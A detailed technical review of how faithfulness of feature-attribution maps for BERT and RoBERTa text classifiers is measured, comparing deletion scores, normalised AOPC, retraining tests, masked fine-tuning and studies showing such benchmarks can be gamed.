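A classifier might wrongly label the review "Spielberg wastes a fine cast" positive because of the name. A faithful map would rank "Spielberg" highest and agree poorly with an annotator, who would mark "wastes". A method that highlighted "wastes" would get a better agreement score but hide the cause of the mistake.

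If a model usually succeeds by using sensible words and fails by using irrelevant ones, faithful maps will look worse when it is wrong. But this depends on which words the model relies on as much as on the attribution method. A classifier might correctly call "Spielberg delivers a moving film" positive because of the name. If it also relies on the name when it is wrong, its faithful maps would highlight "Spielberg" in both cases, and nobody could use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. A wrong prediction can also have a sensible-looking map. If a classifier calls "a masterpiece of tedium" positive because of "masterpiece", a faithful map highlights that word, which many readers would accept as a reason for the label.

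A map can also predict mistakes without reflecting the model at all. For example, a map could give a score of 1 to every word on the printed list of emotive adjectives. Reviews with few such words are probably harder to classify, so wrong predictions would be more common when totals are low. The scores would track the model's accuracy even though nobody had run the model or looked inside it to produce the scores.

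Ye and Durrett's control rules out this explanation for their results, because the version without attributions had the same information about the words. But LIME's scores could still help for a reason unrelated to which words they highlight. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text, so its scores also contain information about how easily the prediction changes, and an unstable prediction may be more likely to be wrong. Shuffling the scores among the words of each text would test this, because it would keep their overall size but break their connection to particular words. If the calibrator did equally well with shuffled scores, its success would not depend on which words the map highlights.

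## Which methods score best on BERT, and can the scores be compared?

No attribution method scores best on BERT in every study. Contrast-CAT, a method from 2025, beat eleven other methods on four datasets, but most of its lead comes from a step that resembles the test. LIME and the plain gradient have each come first in one comparison and near the bottom in another. Deletion scores can still rank methods fairly well for one model on one dataset, but they are not comparable between models, because the highest score any map could reach differs from model to model.

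### Contrast-CAT and its rivals

In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee tested their method on BERT-base classifiers for four sentiment datasets: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, IMDB (full film reviews) and SST2 (single sentences from film reviews). Of the methods they compared it with, five use attention weights, three use layer-wise relevance propagation, and three use the network's internal activations. They did not compare it with LIME, IG or occlusion, and the results include no random baseline.

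The method is based on the idea that a token's activations contain a lot of information unrelated to the target class. To remove it, Contrast-CAT subtracts the activations of a reference text to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for that class. The score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell} w_{\ell i}\sum_{j} g_{\ell ij}\,(a_{\ell ij}-r_{\ell ij})$$

where $a_{\ell ij}$ is the $j$-th number in the token's activation in layer $\ell$, $r_{\ell ij}$ is the matching number for the reference text, $g_{\ell ij}$ is the gradient of the target class's score with respect to $a_{\ell ij}$, and $w_{\ell i}$ is the token's average attention weight in that layer. This is close to input times gradient, applied in every layer and with a real text as the baseline.

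Thirty stored references per class produce many candidate maps for each text. The deletion step keeps only the maps whose average fall in probability is at least one standard deviation above the mean, which is about one map in six if the falls are normally distributed.

These are the areas under the AOPC curve for removal from the top, where higher is better:

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
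|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-CAT | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| TIS (masks groups of tokens chosen from activations) | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| AttCAT (activations, gradients and attention) | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TransAtt (relevance propagation) | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
| Attention times its gradient | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |

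On average, Contrast-CAT's AOPC is 1.30 times that of the best competitor, and its log-odds score is 2.25 times better. The log-odds ratio is hard to interpret because Han and colleagues must have rescaled the values, and the ratio depends on where zero is set on the new scale. Their formula gives a negative number whenever the probability falls, yet all their published values are positive.

Han and colleagues also checked whether each method gives different maps for different target classes. The rank correlation between the maps for two classes was below 0.05 for Contrast-CAT, TIS and AttCAT, but 1.00 for last-layer attention, because attention weights don't depend on the target class. Last-layer attention still had an AOPC of 0.424 on Amazon, three quarters of the best competing method's score, so a map can evidently score fairly well without depending on the class it is supposed to explain.

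The scores for attention times its gradient look like the result of a reversed sign. Removing tokens from the bottom of a ranking is the same as removing them from the top of the reversed ranking, so the paper's bottom-up results show how each map would score if its ranking were reversed. With its ranking reversed, this method scores 0.707, 0.660, 0.681 and 0.709. Its average of 0.689 is almost the same as Contrast-CAT's 0.696, and it does slightly better at bottom-up removal, with 0.071 against 0.075 (lower is better).

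With its sign flipped, a simple method that uses no references and no deletion step nearly ties with the best-scoring method, except on AG News, where it scores 0.379 against 0.434. The sign might be reversed because of a coding error, such as using the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the class score, but this is a guess. AttCAT shows a similar pattern on the text-generating model GPT-2, where it scores 0.043 on IMDB from the top and 0.679 from the bottom.

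### Is it fair to select maps by deletion?

The selection step accounts for about nine tenths of Contrast-CAT's lead. The method's average AOPC over the four datasets is 0.696 with selection and 0.556 without it, compared with an average of 0.540 for the best rival on each dataset. Loosening the selection threshold to one standard deviation below the mean lowers Contrast-CAT's average to 0.577 and puts it slightly behind TIS on Amazon.

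Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defend this kind of selection. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure a map's quality, researchers should search directly for the word ranking that scores best. Their program tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings, extends each with every remaining word, and repeats until the rankings are complete. On film-review sentences with RoBERTa, its rankings scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random rankings, and the search took slightly less time than LIME.

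A measure can stop being a good one once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law), so Zhou and Shah also scored the same rankings in other ways. With the search's rankings, removing 25.2% of the words changed the label on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. LIME did better on the correlation between a word's rank and the effect of deleting that word alone, with 0.527 against 0.438. When they added noise to the rankings, the search's scores fell a little faster than the other methods' scores but mostly stayed ahead. These results are somewhat reassuring, but all of these checks also remove words, so they share many of the weaknesses of the measure that the search optimised.

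A method can score well just by trying many sets of words and keeping the best one. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal gave each method the same budget of about 1,000 runs of BERT per text. One method drew random sets of words and kept the set with the best score. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, covering five datasets and two ways of training the model. On SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, its sufficiency was −0.015 and LIME's was 0.200 (lower is better). The sets were drawn without any information about the model, so the whole advantage came from keeping the best-scoring one.

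Running the model on shortened texts is a legitimate way to make a map, and occlusion and LIME do it too. The model does keep its prediction when it sees only the selected words. But with hundreds of attempts, a search may find fragments that produce the right output by accident. The negative sufficiency on SNLI is a reason to suspect this, because it means that BERT was more confident about the fragments than about the full sentences.

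The Contrast-CAT comparison is flawed because only one method included a step that used the deletion test to select maps before the final scoring. Adding the same step to the other methods would have been fairer.

### The same methods in a different order

LIME and IG are the easiest methods to follow from study to study. These are their comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better. The last row is from Zaman and Belinkov, who used multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R.

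| Study | Data | LIME | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | SNLI, sentence pairs | 0.822 | 0.340 |
| Hase and colleagues | BoolQ, questions about a passage | 0.520 | 0.168 |
| Zhou and Shah | SST, film-review sentences | 0.682 | 0.525 |
| Zaman and Belinkov | XNLI, sentence pairs | 0.297 | 0.304 |

SNLI and XNLI are versions of the same task, yet LIME is far ahead on one and slightly behind on the other. In the IBA tests, IG beat LIME on film reviews and narrowly lost to it on sentence pairs.

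Several choices could explain the difference between the two sentence-pair results. Hase and colleagues removed tokens by setting the attention weights on them to zero. LIME built its maps with the same operation, so it resembled the test. Hase and colleagues also used mask tokens as IG's baseline, which is not standard. Zaman and Belinkov followed DeYoung and colleagues' cut-offs, which start at 1% of the tokens. In a sentence pair of about twenty words, the smallest cut-offs remove at most one word, which lowers every method's average. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which choice caused the difference.

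The plain gradient, reduced to one score per token with the L2 norm, came last of five methods in Zhou and Shah's study, with 0.327, but tied for first in Zaman and Belinkov's, with 0.316. Both studies used the same reduction, so it can't explain the difference in rank, but the task may. In a positive review that calls a film innovative but "slightly cursory", the word "cursory" counts against the prediction. Because the L2 norm discards the sign, it may rank "cursory" near the top, even though removing the word would raise the probability of the prediction.

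Text length and topic also seem to matter. In Han and colleagues' results, AttCAT scores 0.461 on SST2's sentences and 0.644 on IMDB's long reviews, while last-layer attention scores 0.386 and 0.335. But on AG News articles, TransAtt scores higher than AttCAT, 0.347 to 0.289. The datasets differ in more than length, so these results don't isolate its effect.

Zaman and Belinkov also used a test that deletes nothing. It relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs differently. They made maps of English sentence pairs and of their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. A program matched the words, so that the scores of the German "20" and "Uhr" were added together and compared with the score of "8pm". The result is the average rank correlation between the English map and the translated one. Separately,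 they measured agreement with human rationales on e-SNLI, using BERT-base:

| Method | Agreement across translations | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, L2 norm | 0.720 | 0.651 | 0.315 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.059 | 0.395 | 0.295 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.697 | 0.437 | 0.311 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.653 | 0.316 |
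| IG, L2 norm | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.310 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.547 | 0.290 |
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.407 | 0.297 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that different methods are best for faithfulness and for plausibility. The top scores barely support this, since input times gradient is only 0.002 behind the leader in agreement with annotators. Layer activation supports it much better, ranking second for agreement across translations but close to the bottom for agreement with annotators.

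Layer activation is also a problem for the translation test. The method measures only how large a token's activations are in one layer, without reference to any target class, and words with large activations in English may have large activations in German too. Jacovi and Goldberg's principle can expose an unfaithful method, but consistency across translations doesn't prove that a method is faithful. The test also depends on the model handling both languages well. The correlation averaged over all the methods was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages but only 0.14 to 0.27 for Thai, Swahili and Urdu.

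Comprehensiveness scores differ little between methods. Zaman and Belinkov report a standard deviation between methods of 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.25 for the translation test, and they blame noise from damaged sentences. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because comprehensiveness is a change in probability and the translation test score is a correlation. Still, a lead of 0.01 in comprehensiveness on this task is a poor reason to choose a method.

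### When two maps disagree

Researchers also compare maps directly with each other. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, attention rollout and two approximations of Shapley values on five datasets, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of token pairs that two maps put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

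The τ between LIME and IG ranged from 0.105 on IMDB to 0.286 on SST2. A τ of 0.105 means that the maps order about 55% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On an LSTM, τ for IMDB was 0.654. The two approximations of Shapley values had a τ of 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT. Both are supposed to estimate the same quantity, so at least one was probably inaccurate.

Low values of τ can exaggerate the disagreement between heat maps, because most of the token pairs it compares involve words that rank low in both maps. Suppose two maps of a 20-token sentence have the same top three tokens in the same order, and rank the other 17 at random. Of the 190 pairs, 54 are in the same order in both maps. Agreements and disagreements among the other 136 cancel out on average, so τ averages about 0.28, even though the heat maps would look nearly identical to a reader. In a real example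 from Neely and colleagues, a sentence comparing a film to an insurance commercial, the average τ between six maps was 0.01, although five of them highlighted "technically".

Other measures count only the top tokens. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes several of these. Feature agreement counts the tokens that appear in both top lists, rank agreement also requires the same position, and signed rank agreement requires the same position and sign. The result depends on the length of the lists, and *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) describes the choice of length as an open question. Neely and colleagues cite other research that found widespread disagreement even among the top tokens, so the disagreement can't come only from unimportant words.

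Two attribution maps can disagree without either being wrong. The plain gradient and Shapley values, for example, measure different things, so their maps need not match. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, the same kind of altered inputs and the same definition of a contribution. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or word pieces. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a study of data in tables, also identifies the choice of baseline as a source of misinterpretation.

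Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are good. On DistilBERT, the highest correlations were between a method and another built on it, such as DeepLIFT and the Shapley approximation based on it. Neely and colleagues therefore advise against judging a method by its agreement with others. They suggest that people check whether the maps match their intuition for the task, but that would measure how plausible the maps look, not whether they reflect the model.

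### Can the measures recognise a random map?

Faithfulness measures can contradict each other about the same maps. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Guanqing, 2022) shows four maps of a sentence praising a cop story. One measure ranks LIME's map first and occlusion's last, while sufficiency ranks them the other way round.

To decide which measures to trust, they paired maps from LIME, occlusion, the plain gradient and IG with random maps of the same texts. They then counted how often each measure preferred the real map, a rate they call diagnosticity. For each model they used 8,000 pairs from each of three datasets: SST, IMDB and AG News. These are the averages for BERT:

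| Measure | What it records | Real map preferred | Average model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in probability without the top tokens | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in probability with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Correlation between scores and probability while adding tokens, lowest first | 73.3% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | Share of tokens to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
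| Correlation | Correlation between scores and probability while removing tokens, highest first | 66.9% | 87 |
| Decision flip, top token | Whether the label changes without the top token | 8.1% | 1 |

The top-token measure did worst because removing one word seldom changes BERT's label. If neither the real map's top word nor the random map's changes the label when removed, the two maps tie, and ties count against the measure. Chan and colleagues report that up to 86% of the comparisons were ties. The measure therefore scored 8.1% mainly because of ties, not because random maps usually beat real ones.

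The other decision-flip measure avoids most ties by removing words until the label changes. But the number removed also depends on the model's default answer, just as the accuracy curves for positive and negative Yelp reviews did. Chan and colleagues describe the two decision-flip measures as the worst, but on BERT the correlation measure did slightly worse than the second.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the most practical choices on these results, since they do well and need only five runs. Comprehensiveness did much better here than the 39% Zhao and Aletras found with a rescaled version, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the rescaled version can produce more ties and they used different attribution methods.

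Random maps are also easy to beat, and even maps made from the printed list of emotive adjectives would probably score better. A measure could therefore have a high diagnosticity while rewarding maps that only reflect the text. The test also assumes that every real map is more faithful than a random one, which is doubtful for some combinations of method and reduction. Measures based on removing words have an advantage, because occlusion and LIME make their maps the same way. Choosing between two competing methods requires finer distinctions than this test examines.

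Zhou and Shah found a measure that fails even the easy task of scoring real methods above random rankings. It adds words from least to most important and checks whether the probability rises steadily. Random rankings scored 0.599, higher than every real method, and LIME scored only 0.342. This may be because a good ranking leaves the important words until the end, so the probability fluctuates for most of the test, while a random order adds some of them early.

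### Why scores from different models are not comparable

The same AOPC can be excellent for one model and mediocre for another. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two simple models that add up four inputs, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4 \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1+0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Here the correct map is known, because each input's contribution is its coefficient. For $f_1$, removing the inputs from the largest contribution to the smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both maps are correct, but $f_2$ gets a higher score because it depends mostly on one input.

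Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could achieve for that model and text:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The equation printed in the paper subtracts the maximum in the numerator, which must be a misprint, because a perfect map would then score 0. The paper's algorithm subtracts the minimum.

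Now take a flawed map of $f_2$ that puts its two most important inputs in the wrong order. The falls are 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0:

| | Perfect map of $f_1$ | Perfect map of $f_2$ | Flawed map of $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Highest possible AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.775 |
| Normalised AOPC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

On raw AOPC the flawed map of $f_2$ beats the perfect map of $f_1$. Normalising corrects this.

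Finding the limits for a real classifier takes a lot of computation. A text of 12 tokens has 479 million possible orders, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues adapted Zhou and Shah's search. The adapted search takes about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, BERT's maximum. Keeping five partial rankings at a time was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. They suspect that some words in AG News matter only in combination.

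Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve publicly available models, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp and around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

They then ranked the models and the methods by raw and by normalised scores, and measured how well the two rankings agreed, again with Kendall's τ:

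| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising often reorders the models but mostly preserves the order of the methods within each model. It can't change the methods' order on a single text, because every method's score goes through the same subtraction and division. It can still change the order of their average scores, because it gives more weight to texts where the range of possible scores is narrow.

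Normalising may leave the order of the methods unchanged, but it changes the size of a lead. In the toy example, the perfect map of $f_2$ scores 1.16 times as much as the flawed one on raw AOPC and 1.29 times as much after normalising. Contrast-CAT's factor of 1.30 on BERT therefore doesn't mean that its maps are 30% more faithful, and its larger factor of 1.61 on RoBERTa doesn't show that it improves more on its rivals there than on BERT.

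Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw AOPC across models, and they say the conclusions may be misleading. The studies include Hase and colleagues' comparison of two ways of training BERT and Chrysostomou and Aletras's work on unfamiliar text. Their rankings of methods within a single model are less affected.

The upper limit of the normalised score comes from a search that deletes words and keeps the deletions that lower the probability most. A score of 1 therefore means that a map orders the words as well as that search did, which isn't a direct measure of faithfulness. Normalising also leaves some differences between models. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, which traces contributions through every part of the network, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 for the matching RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues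 suspect that how RoBERTa processes text fits the assumptions of attribution methods less well. The two models may also react differently to sentences full of mask tokens.

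## How much of a removal score comes from broken sentences?

Nobody has measured how much of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT's removal score comes from broken sentences, because the test captures only the combined effect of losing evidence and damaging the sentence. Damage can't account for the whole score, since most attribution maps still beat random ones on models trained to handle missing words. But its effect can be large enough to determine which method scores best, and one group built a classifier whose high removal scores come mostly from its reaction to damaged text.

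### Lost evidence and damaged text

BERT was fine-tuned on whole sentences, so a review with words removed is an out-of-distribution input that the model was not trained to handle. Its output may change because the text is odd, even if the missing words were not evidence for the prediction.

The measured fall therefore has two parts. Let $p^*(x\setminus r)$ be the probability that the model would give if it treated the missing words simply as unknown. Then

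$$p(x)-p(x\setminus r)=\underbrace{p(x)-p^*(x\setminus r)}_{\text{lost evidence}}+\underbrace{p^*(x\setminus r)-p(x\setminus r)}_{\text{reaction to damage}}$$

A removal test measures only the left-hand side. We can't look up $p^*$ for an ordinary BERT classifier, because the model never learned to classify sentences with missing words.

The reaction to damage can favor one map over another. "Spielberg delivers a moving film" is still good English without "moving", but without "delivers" it becomes "Spielberg a moving film". Suppose that removing "moving" causes a drop of 0.32, with 0.30 from lost evidence and 0.02 from damage, while removing "delivers" causes a drop of 0.35, with 0.05 from lost evidence and 0.30 from damage. A map that ranks "delivers" first then scores higher at the first step than one that ranks "moving" first, although "moving" was far better evidence. Subtracting a random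 baseline doesn't help, because it lowers both maps' scores by the same amount.

Breaking a sentence can also raise the probability, which penalizes a good map. If the model scores the remaining words as strongly positive, removing important evidence lowers the probability only slightly. This seems to happen, since BERT was more confident about some selected fragments of SNLI sentence pairs than about the full text.

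Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show that ordinary models can handle missing text badly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way, then replaced every token of a text with a mask. With only the text's length left as input, a model should predict the most common class, but the ordinary models did worse than that. Masked language models see masks in pre-training, but usually on only about 15% of tokens, while a removal test may mask up to 100%. Fine-tuning on unmasked text can also make a model lose the ability to handle masks.

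### A classifier built to score well

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately exploited this gap. They put a second BERT model, the detector, in front of a BERT classifier. The detector classifies each input as a normal text, only the highlighted words of a text, or a text without its highlighted words. For either altered version, it also predicts the label the classifier gave the full text. They trained a separate detector for each attribution method, using the training texts and both altered versions of each.

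The combined system then works as follows:

- It passes a normal text to the original classifier, so the prediction and the map stay as they were.
- If it detects only the highlighted words for a label, it gives that label a probability of 1.
- If it detects a text without those words, it gives that label a probability of 0.

These are the comprehensiveness scores with the top 10% of tokens highlighted, before and after adding the detector:

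| Map | Film reviews, before | Film reviews, after | BoolQ, before | BoolQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| IG | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The paper prints the same random results for both datasets, including the sufficiency scores, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

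Sufficiency rose less, by 0.05 on average for the film reviews and 0.20 for BoolQ. On film reviews, the classifier was already confident when given only the highlighted words, which left little room for improvement. Hsia and colleagues reverse the usual sign, so higher sufficiency is better. If the model's confidence in the full text is $c$, comprehensiveness can't exceed $c$ and sufficiency can't exceed $1-c$, so their sum can't exceed 1. For LIME on BoolQ, the sum rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

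The classifier's F1 didn't change on either of these datasets. It fell by up to 1.5 points on two others, presumably because the detector sometimes flagged normal texts as altered.

An ordinary BERT has no such detector, so the experiment doesn't show that published scores are inflated. It shows that a model's behaviour on normal text puts almost no limit on its removal scores. Two classifiers can agree on the reviews in a test set, and have the same maps for them, yet score 0.18 and 0.89. Normalized AOPC doesn't solve this, because its upper and lower bounds come from running the same model on altered text.

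Comparing methods on one model is safer but can still be misleading. On the film reviews, LIME scored highest before the change and attention scored highest after it. The maps were the same, so the new order came from how well each detector recognised the altered texts.

The detectors' accuracy also supports the original objection. They identified the correct case out of five for 85% to 94% of the film-review inputs and 92% to nearly 100% of the BoolQ inputs. BERT can evidently distinguish altered text from normal text, so an ordinary classifier could also react to the difference.

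### Retraining on the damaged text

One fix is to train the model on damaged text before measuring its performance. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", was developed for image classification. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text. The experimenter masks the 10% of tokens with the highest scores in the map in every training and test text, trains a new model and records its test performance. The experimenter then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the map found important words, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

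Redundant words can make a good map look bad in this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", masking "great" leaves "liked", and the retrained model can learn to rely on that instead. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the map is bad or that the text contains redundant evidence.

Madsen and colleagues' version, Recursive ROAR, makes a new map after each round of retraining. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly for the new model, so the next round masks it. Madsen and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which contained the same useful signal. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as removing the inputs in the known correct order, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

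Their score is the area between the random curve and the map's curve, divided by the area that a map would get if its first step removed all useful information. These are the results for RoBERTa, in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset | Plain gradient | Input times gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
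| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| bAbI-1 (artificial stories, one-sentence clue) | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-3 (three-sentence clue) | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

Almost all the scores are above zero, which is the best evidence that removal scores don't come only from broken sentences. The retrained models were trained on masked text, and masking the highlighted words still lowered their performance more than masking random ones. No method was best on every task. IG came first on sentiment and SNLI but last on the hospital records and both story tasks, even though it needs about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

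The main weakness of retraining is that every point on the curve comes from a newly trained model, not the one being explained. The result describes how an attribution method performs with a type of network on a task, so it is little help to someone checking the maps of one deployed classifier. A list of emotive adjectives would probably also do well in ordinary ROAR, because removing those words takes useful information out of the dataset whether or not the original classifier relied on them.

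Masking can also reveal the correct label, because Madsen and colleagues make each map for that label. In their example, the word "and" might be slightly more common in positive reviews. If the maps highlight it only in positive reviews, masking removes it from those and leaves it in the negative ones. The retrained model can then learn that any review still containing "and" is negative. In bAbI-3, performance rose slightly at 60% masking, which they attribute to this leak. They argue that the leak can make a map look worse than it is but never better.

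The size of each step also matters. In the hospital records, IG's first step masked 10% of the tokens, about 51 at once, and RoBERTa's F1 was then 65%. Masking one token at a time, with retraining and a new map after each, brought F1 down to 55% after only ten tokens. Doing this for whole texts would take far too many training runs.

### Making masks familiar

Masked fine-tuning needs only one model. In their 2023 paper, Madsen and colleagues leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they choose a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens. The model therefore learns to classify both whole texts and texts with any number of words missing. In the equation above, the aim is to make $p$ and $p^*$ equal, so that only lost evidence remains.

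They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Performance on unmasked text didn't drop, but training took about twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the artificial story tasks. On fully masked texts, the new models did about as well as always choosing the most common class.

They also ran a statistical test for unfamiliar inputs. It compares the model's internal activations on a masked text with its activations on validation texts, which they had masked at random in the same way as the training data. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently passed when the maps determined which words to mask. Ordinary models sometimes passed too, for instance on BoolQ, perhaps because its training set is too small to make the model forget its pre-training. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that inputs are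 familiar.

With the new model, Madsen and colleagues masked the top 10% of tokens, made a new map of the masked text, and repeated this until nothing was left. These are the areas between the random curve and each map's curve on SST2, in percentage points of accuracy, where higher is better:

| Method | Positive and negative scores kept apart | Signs ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | – | 12.2 |
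| Input times gradient | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| IG | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Occlusion, with masks | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Search for the best order | 56.4 | – |

Madsen and colleagues expected methods that mask words to score best, since the model now supports masking. But whether a map keeps its signs matters more here than whether the method masks words. Occlusion is only 2.9 points ahead of IG when both ignore signs, but 19.8 points ahead when both keep them. A map with signs can leave the words that favour the wrong label until last, which pushes the model towards a mistake instead of leaving it uncertain, so its curve can fall below the accuracy on fully masked text.

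The relative scores were also higher than in the retraining test, at 40.4% against 26.1% for the plain gradient and 45.3% against 32.9% for IG. Madsen and colleagues suggest that learning to handle missing words makes gradients more reliable, but they acknowledge that the leak of the correct label in Recursive ROAR could produce the same difference. They didn't measure the maps of an ordinary RoBERTa because they consider the test invalid on that model, so the experiment can't show how much of an ordinary model's score comes from damage either.

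Developers have to plan for masked fine-tuning in advance, which is its biggest practical limit. Applying it to an existing classifier changes that classifier, so the test no longer measures the original. Making a new map at each step is also slow for some methods. On the 25,000 IMDB test reviews, occlusion took 25 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about half an hour for the plain gradient.

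Even when a test uses an evaluator trained on masked text, a map can score well without reflecting how the model works. Hsia and colleagues showed this with EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and their correct labels. A map scores well if the evaluator can classify a text from the highlighted words alone. They took the label that a BERT classifier had predicted for each film review, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews.

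Those maps are a real version of the printed list of emotive adjectives, made from word counts and a predicted label with no information about how BERT reached its prediction. EVAL-X uses a separate evaluator, so this doesn't prove that the same maps would score well on a model with masked fine-tuning. They probably would if that model uses common sentiment words.

### Blanking out part of each word

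The soft measures of Zhao and Aletras, which blank out part of each token's embedding, are an attempt to make the damage milder. If a token has the score $a$, between 0 and 1, each number in its embedding survives with probability

$$q=\begin{cases}a & \text{for soft sufficiency}\\ 1-a & \text{for soft comprehensiveness}\end{cases}$$

In the comprehensiveness test, a token with a score of 0.9 has about 90% of the numbers in its embedding blanked, and one with a score of 0.1 has about 10% blanked. Blanking worked better than adding noise to the embeddings or changing the attention weights.

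The soft measures preferred real maps to random ones more often overall, but the results for BERT were uneven. These are the percentages of comparisons in which each measure scored the real map higher:

| Measure | SST | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comprehensiveness | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 43.1 | 64.9 |
| Ordinary sufficiency | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| Soft sufficiency | 46.7 | 29.4 |

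On AG News, the soft version made comprehensiveness much better at identifying real maps, but it made sufficiency worse. A partly blanked embedding also does not match any word BERT saw in training. The method resembles dropout, a training technique that zeroes random numbers inside a network, but here the map determines how many numbers are zeroed, which can be nearly all of them.

The dependence on the size of the scores also means that a map with higher average scores can do better simply because it keeps or removes more of the text, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) found. For example, suppose one map gives the words of a four-word text scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and another gives them the square roots of those scores, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both maps rank the words identically, but soft sufficiency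 keeps 24% of the text on average for the first and 37.5% for the second, so the model receives more information with the second.

The experiments used Llama and Mistral, which generate text, and a variant of the soft measures that keeps or drops whole tokens at random. With Llama on IMDB, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while IG kept 18 and got 0.089. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods, losing only to Grad-ELLM, which the same paper introduces. Nobody repeated this on BERT, but the same arithmetic applies to the BERT version, where the average score determines how much of the embeddings is kept.

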